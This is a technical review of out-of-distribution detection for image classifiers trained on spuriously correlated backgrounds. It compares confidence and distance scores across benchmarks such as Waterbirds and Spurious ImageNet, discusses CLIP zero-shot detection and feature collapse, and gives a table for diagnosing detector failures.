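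On Waterbirds, the choice of score makes a large difference. With the same frozen network and the usual threshold, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 4.8% of the empty scenes, while the softmax detector accepted 87.9%. On Spurious ImageNet, softmax did better, reaching 83.1%, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 58.4%, not far above chance.

On UrbanCars, the softmax detector had an AUROC of 38.5%, so it ranked a scene without a car above a real car more often than not. Zohrabi and colleagues use an artificial dataset to illustrate how a biased classifier can be more confident about an empty street than about a city car in the countryside.

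Every score did poorly on CelebA. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the 11 at 57.8%, and it accepted 96% of the bald men. The researchers' own method, which represents each class by several average feature vectors, reached 61.6% with ResNet-50, and between 54.8% and 67.1% across ten frozen networks. The poor results are partly due to the test, since "non-blond" is arguably the right label for a bald man. A frozen network may also have few features that describe hair, because ImageNet has no classes for hair colour.

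Among the existing scores, nearest neighbours had the highest average over all five datasets, 80.3%, followed by the Mahalanobis distance at 72.2%, while softmax averaged 61.9%. These averages favour distance scores because three of the five tasks have only two classes. On the two tasks with more classes, softmax averaged 81.4% and nearest neighbours 78.6%.

AUROC and FPR95 can also rank scores differently. On Spurious ImageNet, a score called SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, accepted 52.6% of OOD images at the usual threshold. This was the lowest share of any score tested, but SHE ranked only fifth by AUROC. A builder who already knows the threshold should compare error rates at that threshold.

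The choice of $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score matters for minority groups. In the Waterbirds version that Zohrabi and colleagues generated, the smallest group has 111 training images. With $k = 200$, a new bird from that group can't have its 200th nearest neighbour within the group, so its score depends on how close the other groups are. The detector may then reject the bird, or the builder may have to lower the threshold. Keeping $k$ well below the size of the smallest group avoids this, but the group sizes may be unknown in practice. The researchers describe the score as highly sensitive to its settings.

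### Why softmax suffers most with two classes

The number of classes limits how many directions in feature space can affect the softmax probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend on one direction, as shown earlier, and with $C$ classes they depend on at most $C - 1$. A classifier for 100 classes can therefore use up to 99 directions, each of which helps to tell some objects apart. To get a confident prediction from it, an unfamiliar object has to resemble one of the known classes in many respects. With two classes, the object only has to fall far enough on one side of a single boundary, and a familiar background can be enough to put it there.

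Zohrabi and colleagues isolated this effect by changing only the last step of their method, keeping the network, the training images and the average feature vectors fixed. One version used the distance to the nearest of these vectors, and the other passed all the distances through a softmax. The softmax version did substantially worse on the two-class datasets and worse by a smaller margin on Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet.

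Softmax discards the overall level of the distances, just as it does with logits. With one vector per class, an image at distances 5 and 6 gets the same maximum probability as one at distances 1 and 2, but the two images get different distance scores.

The relative Mahalanobis distance shows that not every score with "distance" in its name avoids the problem. It starts from the squared distance to the nearest class mean and subtracts the squared distance to the mean of all training images, using the covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ of the whole training set. For two classes that make up shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of the data,

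$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \pi_1 \pi_2\, (\mu_1 - \mu_2)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^\top ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes. The added term has only one direction, so the inverse of $\Sigma_0$ differs from $\Sigma^{-1}$ in one direction too. When the two squared distances are subtracted, everything cancels except terms that contain

$$u(x) = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(x) .$$

The best linear classifier also uses this single number when both classes are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. A boat can differ from all the birds in hundreds of other directions without changing its relative distance. With $C$ classes, the score depends on at most $C - 1$ directions, as softmax does.

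The benchmark results fit this derivation quite well. On Waterbirds, the relative distance reached 59.4%, close to softmax at 62.3% and far below the ordinary Mahalanobis distance at 90.2%. On Animals MetaCoCo, the relative distance and softmax were again close, at 81.9% and 79.7%, but both were far above the ordinary distance at 62.9%. Spurious ImageNet fits less well, with 68.8% for the relative distance and 83.1% for softmax, so the number of directions isn't the only factor.

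A distance over the whole feature vector also has a drawback, because it can dilute the few features in which a new object differs, as in the earlier example with up to 512 features. A builder with two classes therefore has to choose between a softmax score that ignores most of the features and a distance that includes many irrelevant ones. With more classes, softmax loses less information, and using only the directions that distinguish objects can become an advantage.

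### Why results for the Mahalanobis distance conflict

Ming and colleagues recommend feature-based scores such as the Mahalanobis distance, but Zhang and Ranganath found that the Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax on Waterbirds. In the benchmark by Zohrabi and colleagues, it did far better than softmax on one dataset and far worse on another. The table gives their results as AUROC in percent on spurious OOD images. The all-layer result is from Ming and colleagues, the result for the last layer of a fine-tuned network is from Zhang and Ranganath, and the frozen-network results are from Zohrabi and colleagues.

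| Network | Layers used for the distance | Dataset | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | all | Waterbirds, $r = 0.7$ | 82.7 | 79.2 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | last | Waterbirds, $r = 0.7$ and $0.9$ | lower than softmax | higher than Mahalanobis |
| Frozen ResNet-18 | last | Waterbirds, $r = 0.9$ | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| Frozen ResNet-50 | last | Waterbirds, $r = 0.9$ | 90.2 | 62.3 |
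| Frozen ResNet-50 | last | Spurious ImageNet | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Frozen Swin-B | last | Spurious ImageNet | 92.1 | 90.6 |

The two papers that fine-tuned their networks used different layers. According to Zhang and Ranganath, Ming and colleagues combined distances from all layers, which requires a validation set of OOD images to weight each layer. Using such a set gives the detector information about what it will encounter, and the result depends on which images the set contains.

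Suppose distances in an early layer, whose features mostly describe colours and textures, reach an AUROC of 99% on house numbers and 55% on boats on lakes. In the last layer, the figures are 95% and 75%. A builder who sets the layer weights using house numbers will favour the early layer, although it hardly detects the boats. Validating on boats on lakes would favour the last layer, but the test would then no longer measure how the detector handles objects that nobody anticipated.

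A frozen network does not need the extra layers to detect house numbers. On Waterbirds, Zohrabi and colleagues used only the last layer of a frozen ResNet-50, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 100.0% on house numbers and two other non-spurious sets. It is less clear whether other layers help with spurious images. The Gram score's strong results on digits and Waterbirds suggest that earlier layers can contain useful information, but that score also differs from the Mahalanobis distance in other ways. If no OOD images resembling those expected in use are available for tuning, the last layer is the safer default because it does not need that tuning.

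Freezing the network also changes which score does better. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax when computed from the last layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-18, but better with a frozen ResNet-18. The two results come from different papers and different versions of the dataset, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the fine-tuning results below support the same conclusion.

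The number of classes seems to explain the reversal between Waterbirds and Spurious ImageNet, but the results are more complicated with other networks. Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the benchmark with ten frozen networks. The table shows the AUROC in percent for five of them.

| Frozen network | Waterbirds: softmax | Waterbirds: Mahalanobis | Waterbirds: neighbours | Spurious ImageNet: softmax | Spurious ImageNet: Mahalanobis | Spurious ImageNet: neighbours |
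|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 98.6 | 83.1 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| BiT-R50x1 | 69.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 79.3 |
| DINOv2-S | 80.1 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 80.5 |
| Swin-B | 82.8 | 85.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.1 | 97.7 | 96.7 | 93.1 | 89.7 | 93.1 |

The Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on Spurious ImageNet mainly with the ordinary ResNets. With BiT-R50x1, which has the same depth as ResNet-50 but a different training recipe, its result rises from 58.4% to 83.3%, slightly above softmax. The method would appear to fail with 100 classes if tested only on ResNet-50, but to work if tested only on Swin-B.

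Overfitting can't be the main reason the Mahalanobis distance did poorly with ResNets. Zohrabi and colleagues suggest that it may overfit because it has to estimate covariance matrices. But ResNet-34, which has 512 features, a quarter as many as ResNet-50, needs a much smaller matrix and did even worse, at 54.8%. BiT-R50x1 has as many features as ResNet-50 and did much better. The shape of the feature distribution may matter more, since the score assumes that features scatter in the same way in every class, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

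On Animals MetaCoCo, having many classes seems to favour softmax. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax with all five networks in the table, by 17 points with ResNet-50 and by less than 4 with the newer DINOv2-S and ConvNeXt-B.

The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of score. On Animals MetaCoCo, moving from ResNet-50 to Swin-B raised softmax from 79.7% to 92.7% and nearest neighbours from 79.7% to 92.5%. But softmax remains at a disadvantage on two-class tasks even with a better network. Averaged over the five datasets, the weakest of the ten networks with nearest neighbours (77.7%) beat the best one with softmax (72.0%).

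### Frozen or fine-tuned features

Zohrabi and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, at correlation strengths of 0.5 and 0.9. Fine-tuning generally made the detection of spurious OOD images worse, even though it adapts the features to the images the detector will receive. It hurt feature-based scores more than confidence scores. A stronger correlation also lowered performance, especially for confidence scores.

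A likely reason is that fine-tuning favors only features that help separate the two classes. Every training image in Waterbirds contains a bird, so a feature that responds to birds of any kind doesn't help predict the label. A pre-trained network may well have such a feature, and a detector needs it to tell an empty lake from a lake with a gull, but losing it would not increase the fine-tuning loss. Fine-tuning also favors features that describe water and forest, because these predict the label at $r = 0.9$.

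The case against fine-tuning is weaker for confidence scores. Ming and colleagues reported an AUROC of 79.8% for the energy score with a fine-tuned ResNet-18 at $r = 0.9$, while Zohrabi and colleagues got 69.4% with a frozen ResNet-18 at the same correlation. A frozen network doesn't guarantee a good result when the final layer is still trained on biased data. That layer can give as much weight to the water as before. The 10-point difference doesn't show that fine-tuning helps, however, because the two groups generated their own versions of Waterbirds and may have used different scenes.

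The detector and the classifier can use different networks. A builder who needs fine-tuning for accurate labels can classify with the fine-tuned network and compute distances in the feature space of a separate frozen one. Each image must then pass through both networks. The detector also no longer reflects what the classifier has learned, so it may accept images that the classifier gets wrong. That is acceptable if the detector's only task is to find new objects.

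Frozen features also work with little training data. Zohrabi and colleagues reduced the number of training images while keeping the correlation the same, and both their method and nearest neighbours still performed well on the three datasets they tried. On CelebA, both did better with few images than with the full set. This odd result suggests that the distances there measure something other than the presence of hair.

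### Did the network already know the birds?

The excellent results on Waterbirds may depend heavily on pre-training. ImageNet contains dozens of bird classes, including albatrosses, pelicans and jays. A network trained on it has learned what birds look like on many backgrounds before it processes any Waterbirds images, so it can tell a bird from an empty scene without learning anything from the biased data. The results would then be weak evidence of how well a detector works on objects that ImageNet doesn't cover, such as machine parts.

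Several results from the benchmark and the earlier experiments bear on this explanation, though none was designed to test it.

- The nearest-neighbour score did well on birds (98.6%) and on cars (91.1%), which are also in ImageNet, but not on hair colour (54.5%). The explanation predicts this pattern. However, the OOD images for Waterbirds and UrbanCars have no bird or car in them, while the bald men still have a face, so the CelebA task is harder for another reason as well.
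- DINOv2-S reached 99.3% on Waterbirds with nearest neighbours, and its pre-training used no class labels. A network therefore doesn't need labelled birds to get a high score. It probably does need to have processed photographs of birds, and a large general collection will contain many.
- The ResNet-18 that Ming and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds was pre-trained too, but its detectors accepted 58 to 77% of the empty scenes. Pre-training is thus not enough by itself, and some of its benefit may be lost in fine-tuning.
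- On the coloured digits, where Ming and colleagues used no pre-training, the Mahalanobis distance and the Gram score still did much better than softmax. The advantage of these scores over softmax therefore doesn't depend on pre-training, at least for images this simple.

The results make it likely that pre-training raises the scores on Waterbirds, but they don't show by how much. A researcher could test this directly by pre-training one network on ImageNet without any birds and another without an equal number of randomly chosen non-bird classes, then freezing both and running the same detectors on Waterbirds. If the network without birds did much worse, that would confirm that pre-training on birds raises the scores. Until someone runs a similar test for another type of object, 98.6% only shows what is possible when the network has been pre-trained on the object, and performance on that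 other type needs to be measured separately.

A related concern with Animals MetaCoCo is that a network trained on ImageNet has usually learned the held-out animals too. It may place wolves in their own region of feature space because it was trained to distinguish them from dogs, and it would not have had that training for a truly new species.

### Scoring an image against class names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, offers another kind of pre-trained features. Its image network and text network were trained together on pairs of images and captions so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. This allows zero-shot detection, in which a builder describes each class in words and needs no training images.

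The basic method is Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). For each class $c$, it computes the vector of a short text such as "a photo of a waterbird", then measures the cosine similarity $s_c(x)$ between this vector and the image's. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns the similarities into a score:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}} .$$

Like any softmax over two classes, this score can be high for an image that fits both descriptions poorly. The class names add another problem on Waterbirds, because the word "waterbird" contains the background cue. A photograph of a lake may well match it much better than "landbird" and so get a high score.

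The published results are nevertheless high. Zohrabi and colleagues collected Waterbirds results from several papers that used the same version of CLIP, B/16. Three of the methods extend the basic idea. NegLabel adds words far in meaning from the class names, so that an image of something else can match one of those instead. CMA adds neutral phrases for a similar purpose, and CoVer averages the confidence over several altered copies of the image, for instance with fog or blur added. The last row of the table gives the result for Zohrabi and colleagues' own distance-based method, which uses only the image network.

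| Method | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, original figure | 98.36 | 5.87 |
| MCM, as reported with NegLabel | 93.30 | 14.45 |
| MCM, as reported with CoVer | 90.31 | 25.66 |
| NegLabel | 94.67 | 9.5 |
| CoVer | 90.52 | 33.17 |
| CMA | 99.01 | 3.22 |
| Distances between image features, without text | 99.01 | 2.94 |

These three results come from the same method and network, yet the highest FPR95 is more than four times the lowest. The wording of the class descriptions, the temperature, the choice of scenes and the version of Waterbirds could all contribute. Differences of a few points between methods from different papers therefore mean little. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable. NegLabel beat MCM by 1.4 points of AUROC in its own setup, whereas CoVer was only 0.2 points ahead and accepted more OOD images at the usual threshold.

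In their main text, Zohrabi and colleagues give CMA's AUROC as 98.62% and conclude that their method is better. Their supplement lists 99.01% for CMA, which makes it a tie, and assigns 98.62% to another method that asks a language model to describe each class. With either figure, a distance computed from CLIP's image features does just as well on this dataset without using text, provided there are some labelled training images. Applying a softmax to the distances reduced performance considerably, as it had with other networks.

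Zohrabi and colleagues also point out that correlations in the Waterbirds training set don't affect a zero-shot method, which never uses that set. This makes Waterbirds a poor test of whether such a method depends on backgrounds. CLIP could instead pick up misleading correlations from its own training data, where polar bears mostly appear on snow and captions often mention the scene.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP models for such shortcuts in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. To build the CounterAnimal dataset, they sorted animal photographs by background and, for each kind of animal, chose two backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed sharply. Other CLIP models, with different architectures and training data, also did worse on the less common backgrounds, but changing the background had a limited effect on ImageNet classifiers.

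CounterAnimal can't establish that CLIP depends on backgrounds more than ImageNet classifiers do, because the researchers picked the backgrounds for their effect on a CLIP model. Backgrounds picked with an ImageNet classifier might have favoured CLIP. The shared failures do show that CLIP models learn background cues of their own. The test measures classification, but these cues could plausibly affect detection too. If "polar bear" is on the list of classes, a white fox on snow may match it too well. Qwen3-VL-Thinking's low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds suggests that newer image-text models may still have the problem.

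Builders who use CLIP should test it on backgrounds typical of their class names, not just on those common in their own training images. They can also train the text descriptions, for example with background images, instead of writing them by hand.

### Which choice suits which situation

The recommendations below are starting points for a builder's own test. Most of the evidence for two-class tasks comes from scenes without an object, and images with an object, such as a boat on a lake, may be harder or easier to detect.

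| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Evidence (AUROC on spurious OOD images) |
|---|---|---|
| Few classes of everyday objects | Frozen network, last layer, nearest neighbours | 98.6% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on UrbanCars with ResNet-50 |
| Dozens of classes or more | Frozen Swin-B or ConvNeXt-B; compare softmax and nearest neighbours | 90.6 to 93.1% for both scores on Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet |
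| Many classes and an ordinary ResNet | Softmax or nearest neighbours, not the Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis 58.4% and softmax 83.1% on Spurious ImageNet |
| Classes that differ in something pre-training doesn't cover | Fine-tune, then compare several scores | At most 57.8% for the existing scores on CelebA with a frozen ResNet-50 |
| Fine-tuned classifier already in use | Keep it for the labels and compute distances in a frozen network | Fine-tuning made distance scores worse on Waterbirds |
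| Class names but no training images | CLIP with text descriptions | 90.3 to 98.4% for MCM on Waterbirds, depending on the setup |

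## Finding out whether the features or the score is at fault

When a detector accepts most boats on lakes, its builder can replace the score or retrain the network. Trying a new score takes minutes and retraining can take weeks, so it helps to know first whether a new score could work. If the network gives boats and waterbirds the same feature vectors, no score computed from those vectors can tell them apart, but if the vectors differ, a better score might be enough.

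### A linear classifier with access to OOD images

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, check whether the features are at fault by training a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images, then measuring its AUROC on held-out images. This "oracle" can't be used as a detector because it needs labelled examples of the OOD images, which a detector must do without, but its AUROC indicates how much the features differ.

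The experiments used four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16) and three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures (patterned surfaces) and iNaturalist (plant and animal species). On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the images cleanly.

The second step is to recompute the Mahalanobis distance with fewer directions. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

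The three results split the detector's shortfall into parts:

$$100 - A_{\text{Mah}} = \underbrace{(100 - A_{\text{lin}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}} - A_{\text{Mah}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{lin}} - A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}} .$$

In an invented example, the plain distance reaches 70%, the distance on selected components 85% and the linear classifier 95%. Of the 30 points missing from a perfect score, 5 are due to indistinguishable features, 15 to irrelevant features and 10 to everything else. For the two transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. In the earlier dilution example, an extreme case of the same fault, a linear classifier would reach 98% with 100 features, while the distance would reach only about 67%.

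A builder can't simply adopt the selected components, because they depend on the OOD set. For ViT-S/16, the first 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, a score that combines features with logits, are designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID images alone. On the transformers, they performed little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

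The OOD images also help the selection beyond the choice among four numbers, because pooling them with the ID images changes the components. If OOD images make up a share $q$ of the pooled set and their mean differs from the ID mean by $d$, pooling adds $q(1-q)d^2$ to the variance along that difference. In the dilution example, with $d = 3$ and equal numbers of both kinds, the core feature's variance rises from 1 to 3.25 and it becomes the first component. With 1% OOD images, the variance rises only to 1.09. The procedure can also discard a useful direction that varies little, and the loss then counts as "other". The split between irrelevant features and other causes is therefore rough. A better score could recover the sum of the two, which is 25 points in the invented case.

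The rescaling in the Mahalanobis distance can also give too much weight to tiny differences in nearly constant directions. In four of Balachandran's tests, mostly on text and documents, between 9% and 27% of the Mahalanobis separation came from nearly constant directions that contained at most 0.5% of the actual difference between the means. A quick check is to replace $\Sigma$ gradually by the identity matrix and recompute the AUROC. When Li and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 features, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily, even though the model described the ID features increasingly poorly.

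### Does the linear classifier set an upper limit?

No score computed from the features $\phi(x)$ has a higher AUROC than the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density at $\phi(x)$. If both densities are Gaussian with the same covariance, the logarithm of this ratio is linear in the features, and a linear classifier can match its AUROC. Otherwise, a linear classifier may fall far short. Li and colleagues call the part that the oracle misses irreducible, meaning that no feature-based method could recover it, but this is true only in the special case where a linear classifier is optimal.

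In a simple example, a single feature has variance 1 within each group, and its mean is +3 for waterbirds, −3 for landbirds and 0 for boats. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, a linear score has an AUROC of 50% for telling boats from birds, because it ranks the boats above one kind of bird and below the other. Using the distance to the nearest class mean as the score gives an AUROC of 93% with the same feature.

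Unfamiliar images do seem to fall between the classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, plotted the features of a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. The six classes formed separate clusters, and the four held-out classes mostly lay in the middle. Such a plot can distort distances, but the held-out images also strongly activated fewer features, about 6 compared with 10 for known classes. A linear classifier can use that difference because adding up activations is a linear operation. It has less information to use on a two-class task, where the new objects may lie on the line between the two clusters. The bald men in the CelebA plot by Ming and colleagues lay roughly there.

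In Balachandran's preprint, the Mahalanobis distance scored 94.0% on real data and a linear classifier trained with labels scored 91.8%. This comparison doesn't test the limit, so it isn't a counterexample, because the two methods used different inputs. The distance used the network's feature vectors, while the linear classifier used 77 numbers describing how the network reacts to added noise.

A builder should therefore train a non-linear classifier, such as a set of decision trees, alongside the linear one, and try both on an earlier layer as well. If the detector's own AUROC reaches 93%, the features separate the images at least that well, even if the linear classifier scores lower. If every method scores low, the features probably lack the information needed to separate the images, but a limited number of images can't prove it.

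The reference can also look better than it should if the two groups differ in background or pasting. Background and pasting should match across the groups, as in a fair test set, and no object or scene should appear in both the training and the test half. The builder should also train the reference on boats and buoys and test it on canoes. If it still works, the new objects share a difference from birds that example outliers might teach a detector. If it fails, the builder has the same problem that Li and colleagues had with their components.

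### Features that the labels never required

The simplest reason a network's features may not distinguish a new object is that training never rewarded the network for telling it apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an airplane, but dogs also have fur. In a plot of the first two principal components, the dogs almost entirely covered the cats. Neither the plot nor the AUROC rules out a difference in some other direction, which a linear reference on the dogs could reveal.

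Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call it feature collapse when a network maps OOD inputs to the features of ID inputs. They give an example with two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both normally distributed with variance 1, where the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats the input (1, 1000) like any other with $x_1 = 1$, although no training example is close to it. Whether that is an error depends on what $x_2$ represents. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want an alarm, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it.

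A bi-Lipschitz constraint is meant to prevent the collapse. It requires that for any two images

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert ,$$

with $L_1 > 0$, so that different images keep different features. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, approximate it with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input. In a test with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, one method went from an AUROC of 49.8% without the constraint to 95.9% with it, and another from 87.6% to 95.8%. The constrained and unconstrained versions used different architectures, however, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit.

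For a photo of a boat on a lake, the constraint may preserve information about the lake more than the boat. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the constraint depends on a fixed measure of distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for images. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance between pixel values. Suppose an object covers 10% of the image and every replaced pixel changes by the same amount. Replacing the background then moves the image $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$ times as far as replacing the object. A network that preserved pixel distances would therefore move its features further when the lake was replaced than when the boat was.

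Experiments in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) also give little reason to expect the constraint to help much here. It improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images. It also made classifiers less accurate on shifted versions of the known classes. The researchers suspect that features irrelevant to the label, such as the colour of coloured digits, bring in spurious correlations. Making the network reconstruct its input from the features did not prevent collapse.

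Pushing features the other way can also do harm. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each class into a compact cluster, made OOD detection worse. A compact cluster of waterbird images helps detection only if images of boats fall outside it.

### The absence of familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis holds that detectors based on the largest logit work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network has no features for objects it has never encountered, but these objects tend to activate fewer of the features that known objects activate. A network that has learned nothing about boats might therefore detect one because the image lacks the features of a bird.

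To test this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds and boats, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. To find which features respond to the object, they blurred the objects in ID images and left the backgrounds unchanged. They then traced the drop in each OOD image's logit to individual features. For the image with the lowest maximum logit, about 83% of the drop came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. The same kind of feature explained almost all the variation between OOD images.

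Blurring the known objects also reduced the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, so the detector could barely distinguish them from new objects. Since the backgrounds hadn't changed, the result suggests that these logits depended mostly on the objects. However, a blurred patch is itself unusual and may have lowered the logits further.

The hypothesis implies that a familiar background can make up for a missing bird. Suppose bird features add 6 to the "waterbird" logit and water adds 3 (invented numbers that ignore the other class). A waterbird scores 9 on water and 6 on land, and a boat on water scores 3, so a threshold between 3 and 6 separates birds from boats. If the contributions are swapped, the boat scores 6 and the waterbird on land only 3, so no threshold can accept both waterbirds and reject the boat. In both networks the bird features are present for every bird and absent for the boat, so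 a linear reference would separate them perfectly. Under the hypothesis, changing the weights or the score can help, because the bird features survive in $\phi(x)$ and the logits merely give water too much weight. Neither change can help under feature collapse, because $\phi(x)$ no longer contains the features that distinguish a boat from a bird.

The same reasoning explains why dogs are harder than boats for a network trained on cats. A dog activates many of the cat features, so few are missing. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes so similar to known ones that a classifier confuses them with high confidence. Both the fur and the sofa could lead the network to mistake a dog on a sofa for a cat.

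Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that training on additional classes would help, because it produces more specific features. They treated 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as new, and trained a second version of the network on the known classes plus the other 80. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Training classes | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 known classes | 75.7 | 54.0 |
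| 10 known and 80 additional classes | 88.6 | 58.8 |

The additional classes improved the features, but the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all the features, gained less than 5 points. Someone who had used only that score would have concluded that the extra training was nearly worthless. These tests didn't match the backgrounds of known and new objects, so they don't show which score would do better on an image of a boat on a lake.

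### The case against classifiers trained only on known classes

Li and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that a classifier trained only on the known classes is the wrong tool for OOD detection, and that no adjustment to the score will fix it. They first published this argument as a position paper at ICML 2025, but they support it with many experiments.

A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the object is new. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. Logit-based scores separated these known images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The opposite error, accepting OOD images, is at least as common. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, 66.5% of OOD images passed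 the maximum softmax probability threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. When shown dogs, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified them as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

Li and colleagues then go through the usual remedies.

- **Larger networks.** DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest they tested, still left more than 5 points of AUROC that the oracle could not recover on ImageNet-OOD.
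- **Training for low confidence on example outliers.** This improved detection on most OOD sets, but it cost a CIFAR-10 classifier more than 10% of its accuracy on altered images of known classes.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** With keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else, the network recognised bottles and cans as new but not hamsters and mice.
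- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** These measure uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as the known classes get more training images. New objects don't become any less likely in the meantime.

A perfect model of the ID images would not be enough either, since the best score also depends on the OOD density. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID and OOD values drawn from normal distributions with means 0 and 2, respectively, and variance 1. Ranking the values by their exact ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking them from lowest to highest gives 92.1%. Choosing the second ranking requires knowing that the OOD values tend to be higher.

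Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee a result better than chance without assumptions about which OOD data matter, because for any score, someone could collect new objects that it happens to rank as familiar. Familiar backgrounds make the problem worse for a classifier trained on known classes, because they remove many of the incidental differences that let a detector succeed by luck.

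### What high scores on spurious OOD images answer

Nearest-neighbour detectors reach AUROCs above 90% on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and Animals MetaCoCo without being trained on OOD images. The features must therefore separate the test images at least that well, and a simple distance can use that separation. These results would refute the strong conclusion if it meant that such detectors must fail on familiar backgrounds.

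But these results don't test the kind of classifier that Li and colleagues object to, because the frozen networks had learned their features from many more classes than the known ones. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps. They found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for networks whose pre-training had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. That supports the suspicion that prior experience with birds explains much of the Waterbirds result. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, the scenes without a bird or a car in two of these tests should also be easier to reject than objects that share some features with birds or cars.

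The coloured digits are a better answer, since the Gram score accepted only 4.3% of the new digits with a network trained from scratch. So a classifier trained only on known classes can retain the information needed to detect a new object despite a familiar cue, at least when the images are very simple. Li and colleagues didn't test shared backgrounds, and their example with dogs shows that such a classifier can fail, but not how often.

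Their argument is most convincing as a warning that a high AUROC on wolves and foxes doesn't guarantee a high one on the next unfamiliar animal, which a builder can't identify in advance. It is a weaker reason to give up on these detectors, since many users can say roughly which unfamiliar objects they expect. The owner of a camera over a lake knows that boats and buoys will appear, and can test whether the features distinguish them from birds.

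### From diagnosis to repair

The table assumes that the known and new objects are on the same familiar backgrounds. "Reference" means a classifier trained on labeled features from both groups. More than one row can apply, and differences between AUROCs need to be larger than the variation between runs.

| Result | Likely fault | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| All references are near 50% in the last layer but high in an earlier layer or another network | The last layer has lost the difference | Compute the score from the other layer or network |
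| All references are near 50% in every layer and network tried | The features lack the difference | Train on more classes or with artificial outliers; a new score can't help |
| The linear reference is low, but decision trees are high | The new objects may lie between the known classes | Use a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance |
| The linear reference and a distance score are high, but softmax is low | The class probabilities leave out the difference | Use the distance score |
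| The linear reference is high, but distance scores are low and improve with fewer components | Irrelevant directions dominate the distance | Change the score to discount the background |
| The references are high, but the classifier's confidence follows the background | The logits give the background too much weight | Train the classifier, or only its final layer, to rely on it less |
| The reference is high on the objects it was trained with, but near 50% on other new objects | Each new object differs from the known ones in its own way | Use broader pre-training, or a wide range of outliers |
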